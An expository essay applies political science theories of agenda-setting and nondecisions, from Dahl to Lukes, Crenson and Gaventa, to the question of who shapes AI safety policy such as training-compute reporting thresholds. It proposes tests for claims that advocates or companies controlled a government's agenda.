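# Agenda-Setting, Nondecisions and Invisible Influence in AI Safety Policy

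## What it means to have power over the agenda

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and options officials seriously consider, before anyone chooses among them. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon defined the agenda as the list of subjects to which officials and the people close to them are paying serious attention at a given time. That list is always shorter than the list of things people want done. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, attributes this to the limited attention and resources of policymakers at every level, and adds that governments never adopt some policies that reach their agendas.

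Suppose, for example, that a government begins to ask AI developers how much computation they used to train their models. No official asked this a few years earlier, and now companies that report more than a certain amount take on legal duties. A historian who wants to know why can find the text of the rule and the date it took effect, but no vote on whether computation was the right thing to ask about, and no minutes of a meeting where somebody proposed it. Somebody presumably did, perhaps a researcher outside government, a company, an official who had read a technical paper, or several people independently. The record could look the same in each case.

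### Some terms from AI policy

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. A developer produces one by training it: computers work through a very large body of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that its outputs improve. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is something else, the speed of a chip.)

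A common approximation of a language model's training compute, in FLOP, is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ FLOP, which this model would cross if the developer doubled the data. Frontier reporting refers to duties or commitments to tell a government or the public about a frontier model's training, tests, safeguards or incidents.

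AI safety advocates are people and organisations outside government who press for policy against severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI. AI companies are a separate category, even when their executives voice the same fears, because they also sell products and will be subject to the rules. Groups that campaign mainly about discrimination, copyright or jobs also fall outside this definition, though they seek time with many of the same officials.

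### Who prevails in a decision

The modern argument about agendas began with American cities, according to *Power* (Lukes 2005, expanded from a 1974 edition). In the 1950s the sociologist Floyd Hunter described a small elite that ran a large southern city, and his fellow sociologist C. Wright Mills described one that ran the United States. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, replied in 1958 that neither had examined a range of specific decisions. Under the test he proposed, a ruling elite exists only if it is a well-defined group, there is a fair sample of key decisions in which its preferences conflict with those of other likely groups, and its preferences regularly win.

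Dahl then studied New Haven, Connecticut, in three areas: urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision he recorded who had initiated the proposal that passed, who had vetoed someone else's, and whose proposals had failed, and he scored these as successes and defeats. Different people succeeded in different areas, so Dahl concluded that no single elite governed the city. He treated power as the ability to make another person act differently than they otherwise would.

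The power to prevail in an open decision later became known as the first face of power. If AI companies oppose a bill on frontier reporting, advocates support it, and the legislature votes it down, the companies have exercised this power. A major strength of Dahl's method is that anyone can check who won. Open conflict also provides a comparison, because the losing side has already said what it would have done instead. But the method only works on contested decisions, and there may never have been one on the computation question.

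### Keeping an issue away from decision

Another political scientist, E. E. Schattschneider, had already described what such a tally leaves out. Schattschneider wrote in 1960 that every form of political organisation favours exploiting some conflicts and suppressing others, because "organization is the mobilization of bias". The phrase refers to the values, rules and procedures of an institution that favour some issues and groups over others. For instance, a regulator that accepts evidence only as cost estimates will hear more from firms that know their costs than from people who fear a harm nobody has yet measured, even if no one at the regulator intends this.

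Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz developed the idea into a theory of power in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Sociologists kept finding that power in cities was concentrated, while political scientists found it dispersed, and Bachrach and Baratz attributed the disagreement to the assumptions and methods of both camps. They argued that power has a second face, which is keeping an issue or option from reaching the point of decision. People exercise it when they create or reinforce barriers to the public airing of a conflict.

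Bachrach and Baratz drew their best evidence from New Haven, the city Dahl had studied. Its mayor, Richard Lee, worked with a group of prominent residents called the Citizens Action Commission. The commission did not initiate proposals or veto the mayor's, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had almost no power. Dahl also noted that Lee was unusually skilled at guessing what the commission would support or reject. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the record fitted the opposite conclusion just as well, because the commission, or the interests it represented, might have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would oppose.

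This is the problem of anticipated reactions, which the political scientist Carl Friedrich named in 1937. A person holds back or trims a proposal because of how they expect someone powerful to respond, and the powerful party does nothing that a researcher could record. Anticipated reactions can also make a weak actor look strong. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like. Congress passes them all, but this perfect record is not evidence that the president has power over Congress.

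Both errors are easy to make in AI policy. If advocates want a licensing system but ask only for reporting because they expect companies to defeat licensing, a reporting law will look like a clear win for the advocates, even though it also reflects the companies' strength. Companies may also accept reporting because they fear something stricter, in which case their public support for it partly reflects the advocates' strength.

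A nondecision is an act or practice that stops a demand from becoming an issue officials must decide. In their 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, which Lukes quotes at length, Bachrach and Baratz wrote that opponents can smother a demand before anyone voices it, keep it covert, kill it before it reaches the people who decide, or, failing that, cripple it while officials carry out the policy. An example in AI policy would be a ministry that drafts a consultation on frontier models and then, after private objections from companies, deletes licensing from the options before publication.

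A nondecision requires both a demand and something that stops it. A government that openly debates licensing and rejects it has made a decision, while one that never discusses a question nobody raised has made neither a decision nor a nondecision. Bachrach and Baratz found both elements in a study by other researchers of a small rural town given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had real grievances, and no one had ruled against them, but they prudently said nothing publicly. They knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled its affairs by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders came from the professions. The administrators had told investigators what they wanted, so the case avoids the critics' objection that an unlimited number of things fail to happen and a researcher can pick whichever ones suit a theory.

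According to the *Introduction JEPP Special Issue on Policy Agendas* (2006), Schattschneider's work and the idea of the two faces of power made agenda-setting a permanent concern of political science. Kingdon's book and later work by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed from this.

### Shaping what people want

Springdale's administrators knew that they had a grievance. In 1974 Lukes asked about people who don't know that they have one. Dahl had looked for open conflict, and Bachrach and Baratz had looked for covert conflict as well, but they too held that a researcher who finds no grievance must presume that people agree. Lukes thought this ruled out manipulated agreement by definition. The third face of power is shaping what people believe or want so that they form no grievance or demand. He thought the most effective use of power was to prevent conflict from arising in this way.

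Lukes set the three views side by side, in a comparison that runs roughly as follows.

| View of power | What a researcher examines | Conflict that counts | Where people's interests show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional (Dahl) | Behaviour in decisions on key issues | Open and observable | Policy preferences that people reveal by taking part in politics |
| Two-dimensional (Bachrach and Baratz) | Decisions and nondecisions, on actual and potential issues | Observable, whether open or covert | Policy preferences and grievances, including those of people shut out of politics |
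| Three-dimensional (Lukes) | Decisions and control over the agenda, including control that nobody consciously chose | Observable or latent | Stated wants and also "real interests", which people may not recognise |

An AI example of the third face would be a public that, after years of industry publicity, saw the pace of AI development as inevitable, so nobody thought to demand a limit. A critic of the safety movement could give the opposite example, in which officials are so used to thinking of AI danger as catastrophe that they no longer notice complaints about ordinary harms. Both accounts are hard to establish because they depend on what people would otherwise have wanted. Lukes's answer is that people must identify their real interests themselves by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy, but researchers seldom get to observe those conditions.

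In 2005, Lukes wrote that he had been wrong in 1974 to define power as affecting someone contrary to their interests. He argued that power is a capacity, which its holder may never use, and that a person can be powerful by advancing the interests of others. This correction matters when actors believe they are protecting the public, because advocates could still have had power over the agenda even if they were right about the dangers of AI and their policies benefited everyone.

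Some scholars doubt that the three faces are rival theories. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, argues that Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of the six working measures of influence in Dahl's book, that the book discusses instances of all three faces, and that Dahl once showed how to derive some 14,000 different types of power. Baldwin also reports that Dahl revised his definition in 1976, partly to take better account of anticipated reactions. On this reading, the faces are best used as a list of places to look for power, a modest use that doesn't depend on settling most of the disputes over who misread whom.

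Gaventa (2020), in *Beyond the Prepositions*, follows development activists in calling the three faces of power visible, hidden and invisible. In this usage, "invisible power" means that people have internalised norms and beliefs that lead them to accept an unjust state of affairs. Here, "invisible influence" means influence that leaves no public record, such as a vote, a minuted meeting or a lobbying filing. Either can occur without the other. An adviser who telephones a minister and gets an item struck from a draft has exercised invisible influence, which Gaventa would call hidden power. A national advertising campaign may be invisible power in Gaventa's sense if it changes what people regard as normal, even though the campaign is public.

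Weaker groups can use these forms of power too. The Institute of Development Studies' *Power*, a guide for practitioners, observes that citizen groups may mobilise hidden or invisible power. So it makes sense to look for both nondecisions and persuasion among companies and advocates alike.

*Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that people who design AI systems exercise power over users, because the systems shape users' beliefs and desires. That power would extend to AI policy only if it changed what users, or their representatives, demanded from government.

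### Power, influence and the problem of persuasion

Bachrach and Baratz distinguished power from influence, which are near synonyms in ordinary speech and which Dahl used interchangeably. On their account, one party has power over another when the two are in conflict over values or a course of action and the second complies because it fears a threatened sanction that would deprive it of something it values more. Their illustration is a sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man stops because he fears the gun, the sentry has power over him. If he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have stopped anyway, the sentry has not exercised power, because the gun is irrelevant to his decision. If he runs at the gate and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has failed to exercise power and has used force instead.

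For a threat to give one side power, the person threatened must also understand what that side wants, see the sanction as a loss, care more about that loss than about what they would lose by complying, and believe the threat is serious. A company that hints it will withhold its products from a country has power over a minister only if the minister believes the hint and would mind losing the products.

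Bachrach and Baratz define influence as getting someone to change course without any open or tacit threat of severe loss. They use a third term, authority, for cases where a person complies because the request is reasonable in terms of that person's own values. By this definition, Marx did not "influence" Lenin, who shared his values.

They applied the scheme to an imagined southern town whose white residents obey a court's desegregation order. Officials fear punishment for contempt of court and businessmen fear a boycott, so both are responding to power. Some moderates find the ruling or the judicial process reasonable, which is authority. Others think the order unreasonable but follow the people they most respect, which is influence. Most residents conform without noticing that they have reversed themselves, which is manipulation.

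The same distinctions apply to a group of officials who all agree to ask about training compute. One understands and accepts the argument that more computation tends to produce more capable models. Another has not followed the argument but defers to a well-regarded researcher. A third expects bad press, or a hostile campaign, if the government appears idle. They send developers the same form whatever their reasons, and they may not be able to disentangle those reasons themselves. Bachrach and Baratz acknowledged that a person with mixed reasons may be unable to say honestly whether power or influence prevailed.

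AI safety advocates mostly supply arguments and expertise, so it matters a good deal how one classifies the first official. Lukes asked whether rational persuasion is a form of power and answered "both yes and no". He said yes because the persuader causes someone to think or do what they otherwise would not, and no because the other person accepts the reasons autonomously, so one is inclined to attribute the change to the reasons, or to the act of accepting them. Lukes saw a conflict here between causality and autonomy, and no way to resolve it.

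The clash is less damaging to the study of agendas than it sounds, because it involves two different questions. The first is whether advocates caused a government to ask about compute, and the "yes" half of Lukes's answer is enough to make that worth asking. The second is whether they dominated anyone in the process, which is a question about legitimacy. The "no" half matters here, because an official who weighed an argument and found it sound is in a very different position from one who gave way to a threat.

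Still, persuasion in practice is seldom as clean as the philosophical case. An official can judge only the arguments that arrive, and which ones arrive depends on who gets the meeting, who can pay a specialist to write the briefing, and whose paper the official's former colleague recommends. These things are settled before the official weighs any arguments, and largely by factors other than the quality of the reasons. Officials are also limited in what they can check. Bachrach and Baratz held that authority does not require anyone to spell out the reasoning, only that the listener recognises that it could be spelled out. They called authority "false" when the listener believes this mistakenly. A minister who accepts an expert's figure for a compute threshold is usually relying on a justification that the minister has not heard and could not assess. Although the two cases look alike from the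 outside, this is ordinary reliance on expertise if a sound justification exists, and deference to an unsupported number if none does.

### The question, the measure and the rule

Accounts of who shaped AI policy often treat three different achievements as one. The first is getting a government to take up a question, such as which AI models need special oversight. The second is supplying the measure that officials use to answer it. The third is getting the final rule one wanted, including its numbers, duties, exemptions and penalties.

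Officials who wanted to single out certain models could have used measures other than training compute, such as scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, the number of users, the developer's revenue, or the setting in which people use the system. Each measure covers different companies. Compute is practical because a developer can estimate it before training begins, as the arithmetic above shows, whereas nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. But it misses small models put to dangerous uses.

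Different people can be responsible for each achievement. For example, officials might take up the question of oversight on their own after using a new chatbot, a researcher at an advocacy organisation might then suggest compute as the measure, and company lawyers might win a threshold so high that it covers almost nobody. An observer would credit the advocates or the companies depending on whether they looked only at the measure or only at the rule. Similarly, a citation to an advocate's paper beside the threshold in an official document is some evidence of where the measure came from, but little evidence of why the government was looking for one.

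Of the three, the choice of measure tends to attract the least attention, because it looks technical. Yet Schattschneider, as Mallinson (2024) presents him to students of public policy, called the definition of alternatives the supreme instrument of power. According to *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), a comparable power exists inside AI projects, where the people who decide at the planning stage whether to build a model at all also fix much of what follows. They tend to be the people who control the resources. In government, once officials ask for FLOP on the form, people who can estimate FLOP become useful to them, and a group whose complaint has nothing to do with the size of a training run must first persuade them to ask about something else.

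## Can a decision that never happened be studied?

Anyone who says that a company or a campaign group kept a question away from government has to explain why something did not happen. Many political scientists have doubted this is possible. Matthew Crenson made a serious attempt in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), where he investigated why some American cities made a political issue of their dirty air years before others did. Lukes presents the study in detail as an example of how to do such work well.

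### Gary and East Chicago

Crenson first considered whether the cities that acted early had dirtier air or different kinds of residents, but neither explained enough of the difference. Crenson then closely studied two neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally bad air. East Chicago acted to clean up its air in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962.

Several steel companies operated in East Chicago, and the city had no strong party organisation when it passed its pollution ordinance. Gary had a strong party organisation and one dominant company, U.S. Steel, which had built the town and was responsible for its prosperity. According to Crenson, people in Gary expected U.S. Steel to oppose pollution control, so for a long time nobody raised the issue. When activists raised it, they made no progress for several years. Gary finally acted largely because of the threat of state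 or federal intervention, and even then the company influenced its ordinance's contents.

U.S. Steel did little to bring this about. One activist recalled that its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and "pat you on the head", but never committed themselves either way. An open refusal would have given the campaigners something to oppose. The activist wished there had been a fight, because then something might have got done.

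The two cities differed in both their employers and their parties, so comparing them alone cannot show which difference mattered. Crenson therefore turned to interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended to gain less political attention where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry stayed silent about it. A strong party organisation generally held the issue back too, since clean air benefits everyone a little and party machines prefer specific favours that they can trade. But where industry had a high reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, which Crenson attributed to the party's wish to gain influence with industry. Gary had both a strong party and a company with a reputation for power, so this pattern suggests that the company, not the party, caused the delay.

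Crenson also found that cities preoccupied with industrial development tended to ignore dirty air, and concluded that activists who promote one issue may drive other issues away. If the same is true of AI policy, an advocate could push a complaint off the agenda without opposing it.

The measure of reputation is the weakest part of the evidence. Leaders may call a company powerful partly because nobody has challenged it, in which case the silence produced the reputation rather than resulting from it. Reputations can also be wrong. *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (Wolfinger, 1971) cites research in Seattle by Delbert Miller, who used reputations to identify a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of these men favoured a right-to-work law, which would have restricted compulsory union membership, but they were afraid to say so in public, and the proposal failed. For Gary,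 though, Crenson needed to show only that potential campaigners believed the company was powerful, since even a mistaken belief would have deterred them.

### What Lukes asks of such a study

Lukes argued that every claim about power implies a counterfactual. If A exercised power over B, then B would have thought or acted differently without A. When no open conflict shows what B would have done, the researcher has to give other grounds for the counterfactual and must also identify how A prevented B from acting.

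Crenson's study makes a good case for both what Gary's residents would otherwise have chosen and what prevented it. Few would dispute that they had an interest in not being poisoned, or that they would have chosen cleaner air if well informed and free to choose. Similar people in East Chicago did choose it under different conditions. The mechanism was U.S. Steel's reputation, together with its refusal to take a position.

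Lukes made the counterfactual conditional on cleaner air not meaning fewer jobs, which is a large condition in a town with one main employer. If residents kept quiet because they thought pollution control would close the mill, they had weighed clean air against jobs and chosen jobs. The company's control over those jobs would still have mattered a great deal, but one could no longer assume that people in Gary would have demanded clean air if they had felt able to speak.

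Lukes thought that doing nothing, as a silent company does, can also be an exercise of power, provided that a specific action would have had specific consequences. If U.S. Steel had come out for or against an ordinance, for instance, the issue would probably have become public sooner. Lukes also thought that the powerful need not know what they are doing, as long as they could have found out. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if its managers never learned of the danger, because they could have tested for it. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful.

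By this standard, AI safety advocates could be responsible for unintentionally crowding out another group's complaint if they could have found out with a little enquiry that they were doing so. AI companies could likewise be responsible for the effects of staying silent, even if they never thought of their silence as a strategy.

### Quiet in an Appalachian valley

Gary involved a single issue and a delay of thirteen years. John Gaventa studied a harder case, in which people seemed to accept severe deprivation for generations. His *Power and Powerlessness* (1982, first published in 1980) is about the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area in parts of Kentucky and Tennessee. According to *Extending Gaventa*, a later conference paper, most of the valley's land and coal was held by the American Association, a company whose British owners lived elsewhere. Local people faced high unemployment,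 limited education, malnutrition and black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust.

Gaventa asked why people in this position did not rebel, and under what conditions they began to. He mainly compared periods, whereas Crenson had compared cities. The book covers how the company first shaped the valley, a wave of union protest that rose and collapsed between 1929 and 1933, and then voting, local politics and attempts to reform the miners' union. The years of protest serve some of the same purpose as East Chicago, because they show that people in the valley could make demands when conditions changed.

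Gaventa concluded that elites had first won decisions about resources, then used their position to keep threatening issues off the agenda, and over time instilled a sense of powerlessness. This is a much stronger claim than Crenson's, and it is harder to establish. A researcher can ask a campaigner whether they held back for fear of U.S. Steel, but someone who has come to think that nothing can change may not be able to say where that belief came from.

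The political scientist James Scott objected in 1990 that Gaventa might have overlooked much resistance, because people who depend on a powerful company have reason to hide their resistance from researchers as well as from elites. Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, calls this one of the most useful criticisms of the book. He points to two community organisations that grew out of activists' research into land ownership, fought destructive mining and unequal taxation, and now operate across Tennessee and Kentucky. In 2020 he wrote that he had since learned of dozens of examples of organising that he had not observed the first time or that had emerged later.

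If the resistance began later, it is compatible with Gaventa's original account, and may even support it if the company's hold had weakened. But if people were already resisting in the 1970s, Gaventa was partly explaining a silence that did not exist. The same mistake is easy to make with government records. A researcher who reads every published response to an AI consultation and finds no complaint about some subject has learned what people were willing to submit in writing under their own names. People may have complained over the telephone, or to a colleague who decided the complaint wasn't worth passing on.

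### An unlimited supply of non-events

Critics began attacking this line of research before either book came out. In 1963 Nelson Polsby, a political scientist who defended Dahl's approach, pointed out that for every event there are infinitely many alternatives that did not occur, so a researcher needs some way to decide which of them matter. Polsby would accept outcomes that a significant number of people in a community wanted and did not get, but not outcomes that outside observers chose because they personally thought them important.

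This is a good rule that eliminates many loose claims about suppression. But Polsby added that Dahl's method of studying decisions had a reasonable chance of detecting these goals if people explicitly pursued them. People can want something badly without explicitly pursuing it, as the school administrators in Springdale did. A researcher who looked only at the town's decisions would have missed what they wanted.

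Wolfinger went further, arguing that the concept of a nondecision was useless for research because it rested on unrealistic assumptions about political life and required data that were hard or impossible to get. He thought even the available data could not support sensible conclusions about who had power. He added that no scholar had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions, although Crenson's book came out that same year. Wolfinger did not think political science would lose much by dropping the idea, because researchers were already studying most of its components without it, such as the effects of different forms of city government.

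One of Wolfinger's arguments applies to almost any claim about a missing demand. If a theory says that people in a certain position will demand a certain policy, and they don't, then either someone exercised power over them or the theory is wrong. Wolfinger saw no way to tell which. A comparison like Crenson's provides a partial answer. If people in the same position do make the demand in places where the suspected actor is weaker, this counts against the theory being wrong. Without such a case, we can't tell which explanation is correct, as Wolfinger argued.

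Wolfinger also mocked the definition that Bachrach and Baratz adopted in 1970, calling the concept "so protean as to lose all utility". They defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger noted that by this definition the decision-maker seems to commit a nondecision every time he wins. In their study of Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz had counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. They even included a business association's warm support for racial integration, on the grounds that the support helped to keep middle-class and militant black residents divided.

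This criticism is hard to answer, and the reasoning it targets would be tempting in AI policy too. An observer can say that a company is suppressing regulation if it opposes a reporting bill, and heading off something stricter if it supports the bill. Either account may be true in a particular case, but if the observer would accept both in advance, nothing the company does could show them to be wrong.

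Wolfinger also returned to New Haven's Citizens Action Commission, which Bachrach and Baratz had suspected of being so powerful that Mayor Lee proposed nothing it would oppose. He reported that by the early 1960s the commission had a local reputation for doing what the mayor wanted. By a measure based on federal grants, the city's urban renewal programme came to about $790 per resident in 1966, against an average of about $54 for all cities. These figures suggest that Lee was not afraid of upsetting business, but they would also make sense if business wanted renewal on that scale. Deciding between these readings would require knowing what Lee had considered proposing and dropped.

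### Control and bias

*Nondecisions and Power* (Debnam, 1975) makes what may be the most useful criticism for anyone who wants to assign responsibility, which is that Bachrach and Baratz used one word for two different things. Sometimes a particular person covertly keeps an issue from coming up. At other times an institution's general bias does so, even if nobody directed that bias at anyone. A general bias can even work against the people in charge, whereas covert control by definition serves whoever exercises it.

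Suppose a ministry gives the public three weeks to answer sixty technical questions about frontier models. Companies with policy departments will reply in full, and a tenants' association worried about automated letting decisions probably won't. This is covert control if an official chose the deadline to exclude such groups, and bias if the ministry gives everybody three weeks for everything. The tenants are absent in both cases, but only in the first would it be fair to say that someone kept them out.

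Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975). They said their concept rested on the major assumption that, in a reasonably stable political system, the main holders of power are those who shape and reinforce the norms, precedents, myths and institutions behind the process, rather than those who make decisions or set agendas. They complained that students of decisions take that background as given. This is a reasonable argument for studying institutions, but it doesn't answer Debnam, because an assumption about where power mainly lies cannot settle whether a particular person shaped a given norm to keep an issue out.

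Lukes and Clarissa Hayward later had a similar disagreement in *Nobody to Shoot?*, their dialogue about power and social structure. Their main example is how hard it is for poor people and members of oppressed racial groups to find decent housing in older American cities. Lukes uses the word "power" only where identifiable people or organisations could have made a difference, such as landlords who discriminate or officials who fail to deal with a problem they could remedy. He calls an outcome structural if it is the unplanned result of many separate choices by buyers, renters and lenders. Hayward objects that people also create structural constraints and can often change them, so students of power should criticise them too.

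Hayward's position gives good reasons to object to an agenda that neglects some people's problems. But a claim such as "the companies kept it off the agenda" names particular actors, so it needs the kind of evidence that Lukes requires.

Collective action problems may also explain silence, without any control or bias. They arise when many people would each gain a little from a campaign but each can leave the work to others, so the campaign never starts. Clean air is a textbook case. Dowding, Dunleavy and colleagues argue in *Rational choice and community power structures* that both sides in the debate misinterpreted power because they ignored these problems. A collective action problem cannot account for the whole difference between Gary and East Chicago, because residents of both cities faced the same one, but a researcher who had studied only Gary could easily have mistaken its effects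 for those of U.S. Steel.

Not everyone accepted the critics' view that research on nondecisions was hopeless. Lukes replied that they had confused a difficulty of method with a fact about the world, since power may have been at work even where nobody can show it. This is true, but it is no reason to conclude that power was at work. Frey (1971) was more practical in *Comment*, published alongside Wolfinger's article. He proposed that researchers first use theory and comparison to establish who would be expected to press for a change, and then look for whatever prevented them from trying.

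Frey also noticed that Bachrach and Baratz had given a second definition in 1970, in which a nondecision was an attempt to keep an issue from reaching the point of decision. Such an attempt is easy to confuse with a success. For example, a company may write to a minister to oppose taking up a question that officials had already discarded. The letter would be good evidence of what the company wanted, but it would not have changed anything.

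### Five tests

The case studies and the arguments over them suggest five tests for a claim that someone controlled an agenda, whether by keeping a question off it or by putting one on.

| Test | "They kept the question off the agenda" | "They put the question on the agenda" |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A similar government took up the question where the actor was absent or weaker | A similar government did not take it up where the actor was absent or weaker |
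| Demand | Some identifiable person or group wanted officials to consider it | The actor was asking for it before officials took it up |
| Mechanism | Evidence links the actor to the silence, such as a deleted draft or a campaigner who held back for fear of the response | Evidence links the actor to the question, such as a memo whose wording officials reused |
| Rival explanations | The researcher has checked for missing legal powers, lack of time, collective action problems and untargeted bias | The researcher has checked for public events, other governments' examples, company proposals and officials' own work |
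| What would count against it | Drafts never included the question, and nobody involved gave any thought to the actor's response | Officials were already preparing the question before the actor's work reached them |

Few claims will pass all five tests, but a very good result on one can make up for a poor result on another. If a company emailed an official asking for a question to be deleted, and the official deleted it an hour later and wrote back to say so, most people would be convinced without a comparison. It would still be worth checking whether the official had already planned to delete it. Crenson's account of Gary does well on comparison and reasonably well on mechanism. It could also have been proved wrong, because the comparison of 51 cities might have shown no connection between industry's reputation and the fate of the pollution issue.

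Anticipated reactions make the last test harder to apply. U.S. Steel hardly did anything in Gary, so showing that the issue had gone nowhere before the company acted would prove little. Researchers have to ask people why they held back. Bachrach and Baratz warned that such questions might not help much, because those involved may be unaware of what happened, want to conceal it, or be preoccupied with their defeat. Lukes suggested observing instead what people do when the pressure on them eases, as it did for Czechs in 1968, when the state briefly relaxed its control. For AI policy, researchers could look at what officials propose after a minister close to the industry leaves, or at what employees say once they no longer depend on a company for their income.

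### Credit for raising a question

When advocates claim that they got a government to ask about training compute, there is at least an event to study. The question exists, officials must have written it at some point, and the advocates have usually said in public that they wanted it. This makes the demand test easy to pass, but passing it is weak evidence of influence. Policy organisations recommend so many things that some would probably happen even if no official read the recommendations.

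Most of the difficulty therefore lies in establishing the counterfactual. Suppose an advocacy group publishes a report in March recommending that governments ask developers how much compute they use, and a government does so in October. The group may have caused this, or officials may have begun drafting the question in January, copied it from another country, or heard about it from a company's engineers. A January draft would seriously weaken the group's claim to have originated the question, although its report might still have influenced the wording or helped the question survive an internal review.

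Comparison is harder than it was for Crenson, because there are far fewer national governments than cities and they watch one another closely. If one country asks about compute and its neighbour follows, the advocates may deserve indirect credit for the second case even if they never spoke to anyone there. The neighbour then cannot serve as an example of what happens without them.

A decision may also have more than one sufficient cause. Lukes imagines two people acting at once, each doing enough to change a third person's behaviour. He says that each has exercised power in an "operative" sense, but neither has in the "effective" sense of making a difference to the result, because the other's action would have produced it anyway. If an AI company and an advocacy group separately send a ministry the same convincing proposal, each can truthfully say that its proposal was enough to make the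 ministry act, but not that it was necessary.

### A claim that fails

Suppose a government holds a consultation on frontier models. It asks forty questions about training compute, dangerous capabilities and security, and none about how much electricity data centres use. A commentator writes that AI companies kept energy off the agenda. The companies would have preferred not to report their electricity use, and a public log lists a dozen meetings between them and ministers in the months before the consultation opened.

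The commentator has established that the companies had a motive and an opportunity, and that the consultation did not mention energy. These facts are a reason to investigate, but there is no evidence yet that the companies did anything about energy. The log records who attended each meeting and perhaps a general subject, so it would look the same whether or not energy came up.

The commentator also has not identified anyone who wanted the question included. A nondecision requires a demand that could have been blocked, such as a request from an environmental group or an internal suggestion from an official. If nobody raised the question, its omission was not a nondecision, however important the subject may be. A comparison with a country where the same companies had less access to ministers would help. The claim would be more plausible if that government asked about energy, and less plausible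 if it also left energy out.

There are other explanations too. Another ministry may already collect figures on electricity, or the planned bill may not cover it. Or the officials may have been computer security specialists who wrote questions about what they knew. That would be a form of bias, and perhaps a good reason to criticise the consultation, but the companies would not be responsible for it.

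The commentator should also say what would count as evidence against the claim. If the companies had publicly welcomed a question about energy, would the commentator have withdrawn the claim, or called the welcome a clever way to avoid stricter rules?

None of this shows that the companies are innocent. The case against them would be much stronger if someone found an early draft with a question about energy and an email from a company objecting to it, especially if an official remembered cutting the question for that reason. The commentator could equally have used the same meeting log and a similar silence about job losses to accuse AI safety advocates of keeping that topic out of the consultation. That accusation would have had the same gaps, though different readers would probably have noticed them.

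## How to divide credit for a question governments asked

An advocacy group can want a government to ask about training compute, campaign for it, get it, and still have had very little effect, because the officials were going to ask anyway. The political philosopher Brian Barry drew a useful distinction for such cases in a 1980 article called "Is it Better to be Powerful or Lucky?". As Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, explain, luck in his sense is how likely you are to get your way if you make no effort, and decisiveness is how much your effort adds to that chance. Together they make up success, the probability of getting what you want if you do try:

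success = luck + decisiveness

If a ministry has a 0.7 chance of asking about compute without the group's help and a 0.8 chance with it, the group has raised the chance by only 0.1. A funder who saw only that the ministry asked would probably give the group too much credit.

Barry reserved the word "power" for the range of opposition an actor can overcome. For example, a think tank and a large AI company might both want governments to ask a question. When ministers are sympathetic, either can raise the chance that governments ask it from 0.7 to 0.8. When ministers are hostile, the chance is 0.1, and only the company can raise it, to 0.5. Their records under sympathetic ministers look the same even though the company is more powerful, so a run of wins under one friendly government is poor evidence of power. Lukes and Haglund make the same point about countries, arguing that if Mexico's interests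 happen to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful.

Advocates can partly choose how lucky they are by choosing what to ask for. An organisation that asks only for what officials already lean towards will often succeed but change little. One that spends ten years on an unpopular proposal and raises its chance of adoption from 0.01 to 0.2 will probably fail, even though it has shifted the odds by more than the think tank did.

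### Luck that lasts

The political scientist Keith Dowding extended Barry's idea to groups that keep getting what they want because of how society is arranged, which he calls systematic luck. Dowding told Boag in a *New Philosopher* interview that the idea came partly from studying British farmers after the Second World War. The farmers made up about 2 per cent of voters and did not live mainly in marginal constituencies, but both Conservative and Labour governments often did what they wanted. One explanation was that farming was strategically important, so the farmers and the government had the same interests.

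Dowding says something similar about capitalists in a capitalist economy with competing parties. They are lucky because politicians who want to be re-elected look after business anyway, so they rarely need to intervene. They may also be powerful, and on his account we can tell power from luck when someone challenges their interests, because only powerful groups can respond.

Lukes and Haglund accept that a single match between someone's interests and an outcome may be luck. But they argue that a match lasting decades needs an explanation, which they think is unequal power that keeps reproducing itself. Investors constrain governments by deciding where to invest, even if they never contact an official. How much power investors have varies between countries, and Lukes and Haglund attribute this to political choices. Their evidence is Scandinavia, where a social democratic history produced a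 different distribution of income and welfare. In their view, Dowding sees luck because he looks at a single moment, and a longer history would show who built the arrangement.

When Boag put this objection to him, Dowding replied that luck is not the same as chance. He agreed that power and privilege reproduce themselves, but thought it important to know whether people act to preserve an advantage or whether it persists without anyone doing so, because the remedies differ. Lukes still disagreed in 2021, saying that where Dowding appeals to luck, the explanation is likely to be power.

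This dispute is partly about a word, but it is also about whether the lucky group, or somebody acting for it, did anything to bring about the agreement it now enjoys. Lukes and Haglund usually expect that someone did, which seems a reasonable first guess for long-lasting advantages. But a government worried about feeding the country had its own reason to help farmers, whether or not they pressed for it, and Lukes and Haglund say that one must show that power is present rather than assume it.

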